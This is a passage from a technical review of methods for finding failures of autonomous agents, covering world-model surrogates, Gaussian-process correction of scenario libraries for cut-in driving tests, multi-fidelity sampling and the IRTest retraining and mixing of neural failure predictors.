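If exact repeats had counted, the genetic algorithm with the world model would have been by far the best method in driving. The agent failed on an average of 36.8 of the 50 tracks the algorithm proposed, but 33.0 of those failures were exact repeats. The 3.8 new failures fell into about one cluster of behaviour per run, compared with almost five for ranking.

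*DreamTest* suggests that the world model was too accurate for this search because it pinpointed the dangerous region around a logged failure and kept the search there, while noisier surrogates let the search move elsewhere. The algorithm also keeps its best scenarios unchanged, which may have contributed. A logged failure with a very high score survives every round unless an altered version scores higher.

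However, the rule is lenient about what counts as new. A track qualifies if one of its parameters differs in the fourth decimal place, even if the car leaves the road at the same bend. *DreamTest* therefore also groups the new failures by the agent's path, using every number of groups from 2 to 40. Under ranking, the world model reached the most groups in parking and on the humanoid for almost every number of groups. In driving, it led only when there were many small groups.

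### Does the imagined run help?

The world model is trained on more data than the other surrogates, which learn only from parameters and outcomes. To separate the effect of this extra data from the effect of the imagined run, *DreamTest* also tests a version that skips the run. This version keeps the trained network and fits a linear classifier to its encoding of the scenario. The table gives AP on the recorded outcomes for this version and some others.

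| Version | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full model | 0.156 | 0.210 | 0.393 |
| No imagined run | 0.121 | 0.205 | 0.177 |
| Imagined run stopped halfway | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.293 |
| One imagined run instead of several | 0.121 | 0.187 | 0.283 |
| Plain average of the failure scores | 0.127 | 0.164 | 0.155 |
| Highest failure score | 0.039 | 0.191 | 0.217 |

Imagining the run made no significant difference on the humanoid, where the starting posture largely determines whether the robot will fall. In driving, the outcome depends on how the car handles a series of bends, and removing the imagined run cut AP by more than half.

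The driving comparison probably overstates the benefit, though. Without the imagined run, the model did worse than all five older ones, including a neural classifier that had only the raw parameters (0.213). A linear classifier may be too simple to use what the encoding contains, and a stronger one might have closed part of the gap. The runs that stop halfway are also hard to interpret, because they rely on the failure head's predictions at moments it was never trained to evaluate.

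An imagined run can be useful for ranking even when its details are inaccurate. After 30 steps, the prediction error in driving was 0.55 in standardised units, compared with 0.60 for a model that always predicts the average run. The imagined car sometimes keeps driving past the point where the real one crashed. This lowers the scores, but the search needs only their order, which can stay the same.

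Predicting how an agent will fail requires more accuracy than predicting whether it will fail. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compares runs generated by world models with reference runs of the same agents. Even when a model's success rates agreed well with the reference, its runs could show the wrong failures or show them at the wrong time. The generated runs also often understated how much a change to the scene affected success, which is a worrying error for testers who search for failures by changing the scene. *DreamTest* avoids the worst of these errors by confirming every proposed failure in the simulator. It lists readable failure reports based on imagined runs as future work.

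The full method needs ten world models. Training each one takes about 20 minutes for parking or the humanoid and an hour for driving. Once trained, together they score 3,000 scenarios in about 30 seconds.

### A copy of one agent

All the shifted tests in *DreamTest* change the scenario but keep the same agent. No test uses a world model trained on one agent to predict the failures of another, so the results provide no direct evidence on agent mismatch beyond the difference between the finished agent and its earlier versions.

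The design does suggest a way to deal with a new agent. If s_t is the situation at step t, the probability of a whole run is

$$p(\text{run} \mid x) = p(s_0 \mid x)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_{t-1})\;p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_t)$$

Only π, the rule for choosing actions, depends on the agent. The other factors describe the starting situation and how the surroundings respond, which are the same for every agent in the same simulator. A world model keeps these factors separate, at least in principle, unlike an ordinary failure predictor, which combines them. A tester with a new agent could therefore replace π and keep the rest.

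The action head currently learns to imitate one agent from the actions in the log. The log spans the agent's training, so the head also imitates earlier versions of the agent and the random actions they took to explore. On runs held back from training, the head accounted for 82% of the variation in the agent's actions in parking, 79% for the humanoid and 64% in driving, where the agent steers by camera. Small errors add up over a run, because each wrong action leads to a situation that the real agent might never have reached.

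*DreamTest* suggests querying the real policy instead of the copy as future work. At each imagined step, the model would show the agent a predicted observation and use the action the agent chooses. A tester could do this with a black-box agent, as long as it accepts single observations outside the simulator. The predicted observations would have to be realistic enough that the agent responds as it would to real ones, which is hard to achieve for an agent that drives by camera.

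Even then, the rest of the model would depend on the old agent, because it learned how the world responds only in situations that the old agent got into. If the old car always slowed down before a bend, the log contains little about taking that bend at full speed, so the model's predictions of what happens when a new car doesn't slow down there would be guesses. The tester would need at least some runs of the new agent to correct them.

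## Correcting a surrogate with a Gaussian process

A few dozen tests of a new agent are enough to correct a surrogate only if each result is also evidence about similar scenarios that the tester hasn't run. The adaptive method that Feng and colleagues published in 2020 relies on this. It starts from an ordinary scenario library, uses 100 tests to find where the surrogate is wrong, and then estimates the failure rate with a corrected library.

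### The steps

1. Build a library from the surrogate agent and run a first batch of tests, half from inside the library and half from outside it.
2. For each test, record the gap, which is the real outcome minus the surrogate's prediction.
3. Estimate the gap in every scenario that the agent hasn't run.
4. Add the estimated gaps to the surrogate's failure probabilities and rebuild the library.
5. Choose the scenario where a test should reduce the variance of the final estimate most, run the agent in it, and return to step 2.
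6. When the budget for corrections runs out, estimate the failure rate with the latest library, using importance sampling as before.

To find overweight scenarios, the tester samples from inside the library in proportion to criticality. The tester also looks for underweight scenarios by sampling from outside the library, where each scenario is equally likely to be drawn. Half of the tests come from outside, which is a lot compared with the final step, where Feng and colleagues took only 10% from there.

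### Estimating the gap between tests

Step 3 uses Gaussian process regression, the method that the comparison of predictors called kriging. Before any tests, the gap in each scenario is unknown, and the tester describes it with a bell curve centred on zero. The gaps in two scenarios are correlated, and the correlation is stronger the closer the scenarios are. A *covariance function* sets how strong:

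$$k(x, x') = \tau^2 \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_j \frac{(x_j - x'_j)^2}{\ell_j^2}\right)$$

Here τ is the typical size of a gap, and ℓ_j is the *length scale* of parameter j, roughly how far apart two scenarios can be in that parameter before the gap in one is of little use for predicting the gap in the other. A program usually picks the values of τ and ℓ_j that make the observed results most probable.

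After some tests, the estimated gap in a new scenario x and the variance of that estimate are

$$\hat g(x) = \mathbf{k}_x^{\top} K^{-1} \mathbf{g}, \qquad s^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}_x^{\top} K^{-1} \mathbf{k}_x$$

The list **g** contains the observed gaps, the table K contains the covariances between tested scenarios, and **k**_x contains the covariances between x and each of them. The estimate is therefore a weighted sum of the observed gaps. For given values of τ and ℓ, the variance depends on which scenarios were tested, not on the observed gaps.

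Take cut-ins at one fixed closing speed, with τ = 1 and a length scale of 5 m. Suppose the real car crashed at a range of 10 m, where the surrogate predicted no crash (a gap of 1), and the two agreed at 20 m (a gap of 0). The formulas then give:

| Range | Estimated gap | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 m | 1.00 | 0 |
| 12 m | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 15 m | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| 18 m | 0.16 | 0.35 |
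| 20 m | 0 | 0 |
| 40 m | 0.00 | 1.00 |

At 40 m, both numbers have returned to their initial values. Far from any test, the corrected surrogate is the same as the original and keeps any mistakes the original makes there.

### Sharp boundaries

The car and the surrogate in this study are both deterministic, so the true gap is always −1, 0 or 1, and it jumps at the edge of a region. An estimate of 0.53 is wrong whichever side of the edge the scenario is on. A single smooth process has to use one length scale for both the flat regions and the jumps. A shorter length scale would allow a steeper change but make each test less informative. Shortening it to 1 m lowers the estimate at 12 m from 0.90 to 0.14, and the tester would need far more tests to map the same region.

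Feng and colleagues deal with this by sorting scenarios into two classes first. A scenario is *matched* if its gap is exactly zero and *mismatched* otherwise. Gaussian process classification, which passes a smooth function through an S-shaped curve to get a probability, gives the chance c(x) that an untested scenario is mismatched. They then fit one regression to the mismatched tests and another to the matched ones, and combine them:

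$$\hat g(x) = c(x)\,\hat g_1(x) + \bigl(1 - c(x)\bigr)\,\hat g_0(x)$$

Every matched test has a gap of zero, so ĝ₀ is zero everywhere and the second term disappears. The mismatched regression has no zeros to fit, so it can stay close to 1 across a region where only the real car crashes, while the classifier locates the region's edge. After the first 50 tests in the cut-in experiment, this version estimated the gap much more accurately than plain regression with the same covariance function.

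The corrected surrogate is

$$P(S' \mid x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } P(S \mid x) = 0 \text{ and } c(x) \le c_{\text{th}} \\ P(S \mid x) + \hat g(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first line is needed because a Gaussian process almost never returns exactly zero, so without it thousands of safe scenarios would each get a small failure probability. The experiment used a threshold c_th of 0.7. Suppose the surrogate survives a cut-in where the mismatch probability c is 0.9 and ĝ₁ is 0.95. The corrected failure probability is then 0.86. If c were only 0.6, the failure probability would stay at zero. In a cut-in where the surrogate crashes, c is 0.8 and ĝ₁ is −0.95, the failure probability falls from 1 to 0.24.

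Requiring an exact match makes sense only when the agent and the surrogate are both deterministic. If a neural failure predictor gives a scenario a score of 0.03 and the agent passes, the difference is −0.03, so the scenario is mismatched by this definition, as nearly every scenario would be. A tester using such a predictor would have to decide how large a difference counts as a mismatch. If the agent's results vary, a single run couldn't establish which class a scenario belongs to.

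### Choosing the next test

The procedure is a form of *Bayesian optimisation*, in which a program fits a probabilistic model to the results so far and uses a score, called an acquisition function, to decide what to try next. Standard scores require the value of the quantity that the program is trying to improve. Here that quantity is the variance of the failure-rate estimate, and calculating it would require the failure rate itself. Feng and colleagues therefore start from an approximation:

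$$\sigma^2 \approx \sum_x \frac{p(x)^2}{r(x)}\, g(x)^2$$

As before, p(x) is how often a scenario occurs naturally and r(x) is how often the tester draws it using the current library. The gap is uncertain, so they take the expected value of its square, which is the squared estimate plus the variance. Averaged over the two classes, one scenario contributes

$$A(x) = \frac{p(x)^2}{r(x)}\Bigl[c(x)\bigl(\hat g_1^2 + s_1^2\bigr) + \bigl(1 - c(x)\bigr)\bigl(\hat g_0^2 + s_0^2\bigr)\Bigr]$$

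The score for the next test adds a second term:

$$I(x) = w\,\frac{A(x)}{U_A} + \frac{v(x)}{U_v}$$

Here v(x) is the classifier's uncertainty, which draws tests towards the boundaries between matched and mismatched regions. U_A and U_v put the two terms on a similar scale, and w was 0.5 in the experiment.

In an invented example, two cut-ins each have a probability of 1 in 1,000 on the road. The first is in the library, comes up in 2% of tests, and has an expected squared gap of 0.68. The second is outside the library, comes up in about one in 31,000 tests, and has an expected squared gap of only 0.1. Their contributions are 0.000034 and 0.0031, so A(x) gives the second about 90 times the weight. The rule therefore sends tests to scenarios that are common on the road and nearly absent from the library, even when a mismatch there is unlikely.

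A(x) only roughly measures what a test could achieve, because it includes the whole estimated gap. Step 4 has already corrected for the estimated part, so further tests can reduce only the uncertainty s². The ranking also omits the scenarios that the first line of the correction sets to zero. The tester occasionally picks one of those at random. These random picks and the exploration in step 6 are the only protection against missing a region of failures far from any scenario the surrogate predicts to be dangerous.

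### The cut-in experiment

Feng and colleagues used the same 414,770 recorded cut-ins, grid of 3,420 cells and simulated car as in their earlier study. The library from their deliberately dissimilar surrogate, the full velocity difference model, contained 342 of the cells. After 50 initial tests, they ran 50 adaptive ones. The gap shrank considerably within the first five adaptive tests and had almost disappeared after all 50. The computation took 48 seconds on an ordinary workstation.

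| Method | Tests for a relative half-width of 0.2 |
| --- | --- |
| Random testing | 190,000 |
| Fixed library | 2,090 |
| Adaptive library | 121 (50 + 50 + 21) |

All three methods converged on the same accident rate. Over 100 repeats, the adaptive method needed 121.4 tests on average, with a standard deviation of 18.5, and always needed fewer than the fixed library. Every repeat starts with 100 tests, so all the variation comes from the last stage, which averages 21 tests. Because 10% of tests still go outside the library, even a perfect library would need about 11 tests in that stage, so the correction left little room for improvement.

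According to the abstract, the method speeds up testing by "a few orders of magnitude". That is true compared with random testing, where the saving is 1,570-fold, but the relevant comparison for the correction is the fixed library, where the saving is 17-fold. The 17-fold saving grows with the precision the tester wants, because the 100 correction tests only have to be run once. The table scales the published counts by the usual rule that halving the half-width takes four times as many tests.

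| Relative half-width | Fixed library | Adaptive library | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 930 | 109 | 9 times |
| 0.2 | 2,090 | 121 | 17 times |
| 0.1 | 8,360 | 184 | 45 times |
| 0.05 | 33,440 | 436 | 77 times |

The saving can't exceed 2,090/21, or about 100 times, which fits the "10-100 times" that Feng and colleagues give in their conclusion.

The saving also depends on starting with a bad surrogate. A tester who happened to pick the intelligent driver model, which needs only about 115 tests without correction, would have gained nothing from the adaptive method. The method is useful as protection against a bad choice, since 100 extra tests are far fewer than 2,000.

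Having only two parameters also helped. In a plane where both cars crash at short ranges and high closing speeds, the mismatches tend to lie along the edges of the crash regions, where the classifier finds them easily. An isolated pocket would have been harder to find. About 25 of the first tests fell among the 3,078 scenarios outside the library, and they would have had a 78% chance of missing a pocket of 30 underweight scenarios.

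### Learning from two simulators

Gong, Feng and Pan (2022), in *An adaptive multi-fidelity sampling framework for safety analysis*, avoid the sharp boundary in a different way. Their Gaussian process predicts the smallest distance between the two cars during a run, which changes fairly smoothly from one cut-in to the next. A run counts as an accident if this distance falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0 m, a run with a predicted distance of 5 m and a standard deviation of 1 m is almost certainly safe, while one with a predicted distance of 1 m and a standard deviation of 2 m has a 31% chance of an accident.

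If P(x) is that chance, their measure of the remaining uncertainty is

$$U = \sum_x p(x)\sqrt{P(x)\bigl(1 - P(x)\bigr)}$$

The next test is the one expected to reduce U most. The method needs no surrogate agent or library. It starts with 16 random tests and ends by calculating the accident rate directly from the fitted model instead of reweighting results.

On the cut-in task, the method needed 83 tests before 70% of repeated runs came within 10% of the true accident rate. Gong and colleagues compare this with the adaptive library, which needed 121 tests to reach about the same precision. The two results aren't quite comparable, because Gong and colleagues tested a different car, one that follows the intelligent driver model, and counted an accident at 0 m instead of 1 m. Their estimate is also biased, unlike one from importance sampling, because any errors in the model carry over to the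 accident rate read from it.

The second part of their work adds a cheaper simulator. They write the result of the costly simulator as the result of the cheap one plus a difference:

$$f_{\text{costly}}(x) = f_{\text{cheap}}(x) + d(x)$$

Each term on the right has its own Gaussian process. A run that takes little computation improves the estimate of the first term, and a run that takes more also provides information about the difference. For each simulator, the program finds the scenario that would reduce U most, divides that reduction by the computation a run takes, and picks the simulator with the higher ratio.

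In the experiment, the simulator that needs the most computation updates the cars' positions every 0.2 seconds, and the others update them less often. An accident means two cars coming within 3 m of each other. The last column gives the computation needed for 70% of 50 repeated runs to come within 10% of the true value, where one run of the 0.2-second simulator counts as 1.

| Time step of the cheap simulator | Cheap runs for the price of one costly run | Error in accident rate if used alone | Total cost |
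| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None used | – | – | 82 |
| 0.5 s | 2.5 | 8% | 42 |
| 1 s | 5 | 19% | 38 |
| 2 s | 10 | 25% | 39 |
| 5 s | 25 | 217% | over 60 |

The first three fast simulators halve the computation needed, although their accident rates are off by up to a quarter. In one typical experiment, the program scattered fast runs over the whole plane and placed most slow ones along the accident boundary. The simulator with a 5-second time step is too crude and produces a whole region of accidents that don't happen in the slow simulator. The program began with 200 of these crude runs. The selection rule partly compensated by choosing about 4 fast runs for every slow one, compared with 8 when the time step was 2 seconds, but convergence was still slightly slower than with no fast simulator.

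In this experiment, the faster simulator contains the same car as the slower one, so the difference d is a simulation error, not a mismatch between agents. But the formula has the same form as a surrogate plus a gap, and a surrogate agent could replace the faster simulator. In that case, the last row suggests that using a surrogate agent too unlike the real one may be worse than using none.

*CAMERA* (2022), a general method for estimating failure probabilities, also uses a Gaussian process to choose both a scenario and a simulator. It then uses the finished Gaussian process to decide where to sample, and estimates the failure probability by importance sampling rather than from the Gaussian process itself.

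### More than two parameters

Feng and colleagues leave scenarios with many parameters as an open problem, and Gong and colleagues don't attempt them. These scenarios are difficult because each test gives information only about nearby scenarios. If the length scale is a fifth of each parameter's range, a grid of about 25 tests covers two parameters, but ten parameters would need 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million. Choosing the next test also becomes harder, because a computer can score all 3,420 cut-ins but not every scenario in a large space.

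#### Compressing the scenario

Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues (2024) at Waymo took the approach furthest towards real traffic in *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, using 44,911 recorded stretches of driving. One neural network turns an overhead picture of each recording into 512 numbers, and another compresses these to 12, few enough for a Gaussian process. A driving program re-drives each recording 32 times in simulation. The Gaussian process predicts the 25th percentile of the time to collision over those runs, and the 1% of recordings with the lowest values count as near-accidents. To reduce computation, some evaluations use only 5 of the 32 runs.

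The budget for fitting the process was equivalent to 50 full evaluations, 20 chosen at random and 30 in two batches. For each batch, the program picked the recordings that would most reduce the average of P(1 − P), which is an upper limit on the variance of the estimated rate. Sinha and colleagues then used the finished model to draw about 2,250 recordings for importance sampling. The relative variance in the table is the variance of the estimated rate divided by the square of the true rate.

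| How the recordings were ranked | Near-accidents found | Relative variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian process, chosen tests, cheap and full | 51% | 0.009 |
| Gaussian process, random tests, cheap and full | 46% | 0.014 |
| Gaussian process, chosen tests, full only | 39% | 0.010 |
| Gaussian process, random tests, full only | 37% | 0.057 |
| Difficulty predictor trained on other versions of the driving program | 5% | 0.054 |
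| Random scores | 5% | 0.135 |

Most of the gain in near-accidents found comes from fitting a Gaussian process, and some comes from the evaluations that take little compute. Choosing the tests carefully adds only two to five percentage points. It helps more in reducing the variance, at least when there are no low-compute evaluations.

The abstract reports a variance 15 times smaller than with random testing. But the random baseline in the table is unusually poor, because it draws recordings in proportion to random scores, and the unequal weights add variance. For 2,250 equally likely draws at a 1% rate, the formula for plain random testing gives a relative variance of 0.044, which makes the gain about fivefold. The difficulty predictor was no better than plain random testing calculated this way. It is the closest thing here to a conventional surrogate, since it learned from simulations of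 various earlier planners, and 50 evaluations of the actual program were far more useful.

The method selects from existing recordings, so it can't generate new scenarios. Sinha and colleagues also point out that it requires a continuous measure of performance, so it is of limited use when a test returns only pass or fail. Near-accidents at a rate of 1% are also much more common than the crashes testers most want to count.

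#### A guarantee on the estimate

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use a Gaussian process for a narrower job. Their process learns the outline of the failure region, choosing most tests where the predicted outcome is close to even or very uncertain. They draw a share α of the final tests from inside that outline and the rest from the natural distribution, so no result can have a weight above 1/(1 − α). With confidence 1 − δ, the true failure rate then satisfies

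$$m \le \hat m + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V \ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

where V̂ is the variance of the weighted results. This holds for any number of tests n and any outline, however bad. The measured half-width offers no such protection.

The protection requires many tests when failures are rare. At 95% confidence with α = 0.5, the last term alone is about 17/n, so showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes more than 170,000 tests even if the outline is perfect. About 30,000 random tests without a failure would show the same. The bound does tighten faster than random testing's as tests accumulate. On a cruise-control example, Dietrich and colleagues found that its excess over the true failure rate shrank roughly as 1/n, compared with 1/√n for random testing. They also applied the method to a four-rotor drone, which has many more dimensions.

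#### Other kinds of model

Predicting whether two systems match doesn't require a Gaussian process. Sorokin and colleagues use nearest neighbours or decision trees to predict whether two simulators match, in scenarios with up to ten parameters. They train the classifier once, before the search starts. In a small audit of scenarios from the search, its recall on the braking task was 72%, compared with 97% on the training data. Feng and colleagues refit their classifier after every test, which takes little computation with 100 tests and lets the classifier adapt as the search moves into new regions.

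*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes high-dimensional scenarios as unsolved by earlier adaptive methods, and combines several surrogate agents instead of mapping the gap between a single surrogate and the real agent. Yang and colleagues also consider searches based on Gaussian processes largely restricted to simple scenarios. The number of tests is another obstacle, because a standard Gaussian process stores a covariance for every pair of tests. For the 150,000 tests in Yang and colleagues' longest experiments, these covariances would take up about 180 gigabytes.

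## Updating neural surrogates during testing

A Gaussian process learns a lot from each test but scales poorly to many tests or many parameters. A neural network can handle both, so a tester who can run thousands of tests can keep training one as the results come in. Yang and colleagues do this in intelligent resilience testing (IRTest), which starts with a failure predictor trained on another agent, uses it to choose tests for the agent under test, and adjusts it to fit the results. IRTest has two versions. *Retraining* changes the whole network and is meant for a very large number of tests. *Mixing* combines several existing predictors, adjusts only their weights, and is meant for fewer tests.

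### How IRTest chooses tests

Both versions use the same sampling rule. The tester sets a cut-off c for the failure score, usually 0.5, and an exploration rate ε. Each test then starts with a scenario drawn from the natural distribution. With probability ε, the tester runs that scenario whatever its score. Otherwise, the tester keeps drawing until a scenario scores above the cut-off, and runs that one. The probability of testing scenario x is therefore

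$$q(x) = \varepsilon\,p(x) + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{p(x)\,\mathbb{1}[f(x) > c]}{\phi}$$

Here 𝟙 is 1 if the score is above the cut-off and 0 otherwise, and φ is the share of natural scenarios that score above the cut-off. If the predictor flags 10% of natural scenarios and ε is 0.05, 95.5% of tests use flagged scenarios.

The rule does not depend on how far a score is above the cut-off. If two flagged scenarios score 0.51 and 0.99, but the lower-scoring one is ten times as common in normal use, the tester runs it ten times as often as the other.

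Yang and colleagues call this a Bayesian optimisation strategy, but they use the term loosely. In *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (2018), the acquisition function takes the model's uncertainty into account. The upper confidence bound, a common choice in *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026), adds a multiple of that uncertainty to the model's prediction. Suppose the predicted danger is 0.6 ± 0.05 in scenario A and 0.4 ± 0.3 in scenario B. Adding one standard deviation gives 0.65 for A and 0.70 for B, so the program tests B, where the prediction is less certain.

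IRTest's network returns a single score with no measure of uncertainty. With a cut-off of 0.5, the tester would run A but reach B only through the random draws. Those draws happen at a fixed rate and fall mostly where natural scenarios are common, even if the network already has thousands of results there. The rule is closer to an ε-greedy strategy from reinforcement learning, in which a program usually takes the action it currently estimates to be best and occasionally acts at random.

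### Retraining the network

In the retraining version, the tester pauses after every 5,000 tests and trains the network with two passes over all the results so far. The updated network then chooses the next 5,000 tests. Yang and colleagues ran 150,000 tests for each of their three tasks, or 30 rounds per task. By the end, the network has trained on the earliest results 60 times and on the latest only twice.

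The table shows how the predictors performed with ε at 0.2 and a cut-off of 0.5, measured on the separate set of 200,000 labelled runs. The last column gives the precision at the cut-off that catches half of all failures.

| Task | Tests so far | AP | Precision | Recall | Precision at 50% recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pursuit game | 0 | 0.081 | 5.8% | 56% | 6.2% |
| | 25,000 | 0.115 | 14.4% | 32% | 9.3% |
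| | 150,000 | 0.156 | 24.8% | 24% | 11.7% |
| Landmark game | 0 | 0.119 | 13.7% | 37% | 11.5% |
| | 25,000 | 0.405 | 30.3% | 64% | 39.1% |
| | 150,000 | 0.592 | 63.9% | 51% | 65.3% |
| Walker | 0 | 0.182 | 17.2% | 41% | 15.1% |
| | 25,000 | 0.225 | 28.2% | 32% | 19.5% |
| | 150,000 | 0.267 | 35.3% | 27% | 20.9% |

Average precision rose on every task. It rose most, by a factor of five, in the landmark game, where agent mismatch had also hurt prediction most. In the pursuit game and the walker task, the retrained predictors slightly outperformed the reference predictors that had learned offline from the tested agent's own runs (0.151 and 0.214).

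#### Higher precision, lower recall

Precision in the pursuit game more than quadrupled, from 5.8% to 24.8%, but recall fell from 56% to 24%. A tester who ran only the flagged scenarios would waste far fewer tests but miss three quarters of the failures, up from less than half. When recall was held at 50%, precision less than doubled. Better ranking therefore explains only part of the increase at the fixed cut-off, and the rest comes from the network flagging fewer scenarios.

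Class balancing can explain this, because it makes a score of 0.5 mean average risk for the training data. The offline data came from natural sampling, while the test results come mostly from scenarios that the network flagged and so contain many more failures. The published precision implies that about 5% of the pursuit tests ended in failure at the start and about 20% by the end.

Suppose failures make up 3% of the offline data and 15% of the test results. By the balancing formula, a scenario with a 10% chance of failure should score 0.78 after offline training and 0.39 after retraining. It drops out of the flagged set even though its chance of failure hasn't changed. The remaining flagged scenarios fail more often, which raises the failure rate in the next batch of results, and retraining on that batch lowers the network's scores again. Yang and colleagues also attribute the growing precision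 to the rising failure rate in the new data.

A tester can offset much of this by lowering the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.3 and ε at 0.05, the pursuit predictor ended with a recall of 71%, a precision of 8% and almost the same AP (0.150). Raising the cut-off was harmful. In the landmark game, a cut-off of 0.7 gave a precision of 94% but a recall of only 14%, and AP ended at 0.493 instead of 0.592 because the network learned from a much narrower set of scenarios.

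#### The cost of finding a flagged scenario

For the walker, the tester can draw and reject scenarios in almost no time. In the two games, the network needs five of the 50 frames to give a score, so the tester has to start many games and abandon most of them.

At the end of the pursuit experiment, precision and recall were almost equal, so the network flagged about as many scenarios as there were failures, at most 3.3% of the total. Finding one flagged game would take at least 30 starts, or about three full games' worth of frames. Each guided test was at least seven times as likely to end in failure as a random one, but the advantage per simulated frame was at most a little over twofold. The per-frame figure matters less if the tester is short of something other than simulation time, such as people to examine completed runs.

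### Forgetting

Retraining can also make the network less accurate on scenarios it previously scored accurately, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. The network uses the same weights for every scenario, so a change that makes its scores more accurate in one region can alter its scores in regions that have no new data to correct them. In IRTest, the new data come mainly from flagged scenarios, so accuracy is most likely to drop on the others.

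There are three common types of remedy for forgetting. *Replay* mixes old examples into the new training data. *Regularisation* penalises changes to the weights, especially those that mattered for earlier data. *Parameter isolation* reserves some weights for the old data and lets only the others change. Yang and colleagues chose a simpler method and limited each round of training to two passes. This slows forgetting but doesn't stop it, because the passes add up over 30 rounds.

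Replay would be easy to add, since the tester still has the offline data. But those data describe a different agent, and the network should forget what it learned from scenarios in which the two agents differ. Replay would keep training it on the old agent's failures, including those the new agent doesn't share. Yang and colleagues don't report an experiment with replay, so it isn't clear whether it would help more than it hurts.

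Random tests also protect the network against forgetting, because they keep supplying results from scenarios that it scores as safe. The table shows AP after 150,000 tests for different exploration rates, with recall in brackets. The cut-off is 0.5 throughout.

| ε | Pursuit game | Landmark game | Walker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.127 (10%) | 0.580 (40%) | 0.201 (4%) |
| 0.05 | 0.145 (14%) | 0.583 (44%) | 0.259 (16%) |
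| 0.2 | 0.156 (24%) | 0.592 (51%) | 0.267 (27%) |
| 0.5 | 0.149 (42%) | 0.587 (67%) | 0.245 (45%) |
| 0.7 | 0.140 (52%) | 0.575 (70%) | 0.231 (53%) |

The walker run with no exploration shows the danger most clearly. AP rose from 0.182 to 0.233 over the first 25,000 tests, then fell to 0.201 by the end. Over the same period, precision fell from 37% to 30% and recall from 22% to 4%. A stricter cut-off alone would have raised precision, so the ranking had got worse. Likely causes are forgetting and memorising the same narrow set of results after dozens of passes. Rerunning the network on held-out data from the original surrogate agent would help separate the two, though some of the lost accuracy there would be intended.

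In the landmark game, by contrast, the exploration rate hardly affected AP. Yang and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.2 for retraining, which has the highest AP in each column of the published table. The leads are small, though, and the table gives one value per setting, with no spread over repeated runs. They also compared the settings on the same 200,000 labelled runs they used for the reported results. A tester with a new agent would have to choose ε without such a set.

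Exploration finds more failures when failures are more common. At an ε of 0.2, 150,000 tests include 30,000 natural draws. If the agent fails in 3% of scenarios, those draws contain about 900 failures, enough to train the network on regions it had scored as safe. If it fails in 5 of every 10,000 scenarios, like the car in the cut-in study, they would contain about 15.

### What the old agent's data contribute

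IRTest's premise is that a surrogate trained on another agent gives the tester a head start. Comparing the surrogate with a network trained from random weights on the same number of tests would measure that head start, but Yang and colleagues don't report this comparison.

A comparison with a network trained without the old agent's data would be most interesting for the landmark game, where the network's AP rose from 0.119 to 0.592. Most of its final performance must have come from the new tests. The old agent's data may have helped mainly by directing the early tests towards failures, and a network that started with a few thousand random tests instead might have caught up soon afterwards. With only a few hundred tests, the old data would probably matter much more, because a new network would have almost no failures to learn from.

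The reference predictors learned only from runs of the tested agent, and those runs weren't selected for danger. So when the retrained walker network beats its reference, the reason could be the old agent's data, the selection of tests, or both.

### Mixing several predictors

A network with about 200,000 adjustable weights needs a lot of data to retrain. The mixing version of IRTest therefore leaves its predictors unchanged and combines their scores:

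$$f_\alpha(x) = \alpha_1 f_1(x) + \alpha_2 f_2(x) + \alpha_3 f_3(x)$$

The mixing weights α can't be negative and must add up to 1, so with three predictors there are only two numbers to learn. Each weight starts at one third.

The way IRTest learns them is indirect. After every 5,000 tests, it trains a *copy* of each predictor on the results and combines the copies using the current mixing weights. It then looks for new mixing weights that bring the combined score of the unchanged predictors as close as possible to that of the copies, over all the scenarios tested so far:

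$$\min_\alpha \; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{tests}} \Bigl[\sum_j \alpha_j^{\text{old}}\,\hat f_j(x) - \sum_j \alpha_j\,f_j(x)\Bigr]^2$$

The hat marks a retrained copy. Suppose the original predictors give a scenario scores of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3, which average 0.4, and the retrained copies' scores average 0.6. Weighting the original scores by 0.11, 0.78 and 0.11 would raise their average to about 0.6. Many other sets of weights would do the same for this scenario, but very few would fit thousands of scenarios at once.

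IRTest fits the weights to the copies' predictions, so any error the copies acquire in retraining can affect the weights. A more direct method would fit the weights to the test results themselves. Yang and colleagues don't compare the two methods.

A mixture is also limited because its score always lies between the lowest and the highest of its three predictors' scores. If all three score a dangerous scenario below 0.5, no choice of weights can flag it, however many times the agent fails there in random tests. A retrained network could learn to flag it.

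#### Correcting for how the tests were chosen

Because the tests overrepresent flagged scenarios, IRTest multiplies each result's loss by the usual importance weight when it trains the copies:

$$W(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)/\phi} & \text{flagged} \\[2ex] \dfrac{1}{\varepsilon} & \text{not flagged} \end{cases}$$

If ε is 0.05 and the predictor flags 10% of scenarios, a flagged scenario has a weight of 1/(0.05 + 0.95/0.1), or about 0.105, and an unflagged one has a weight of 1/0.05, or 20. In a round of 5,000 tests, about 4,775 use flagged scenarios and 225 use unflagged ones. After weighting, the flagged tests count as about 500 and the unflagged tests as 4,500, which restores the natural proportions of 10% and 90%.

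The correction makes the results noisier because it gives 225 of the 5,000 tests 90% of the total weight. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the 5,000 weighted tests are about as informative as 280 natural ones for estimating an average over all scenarios.

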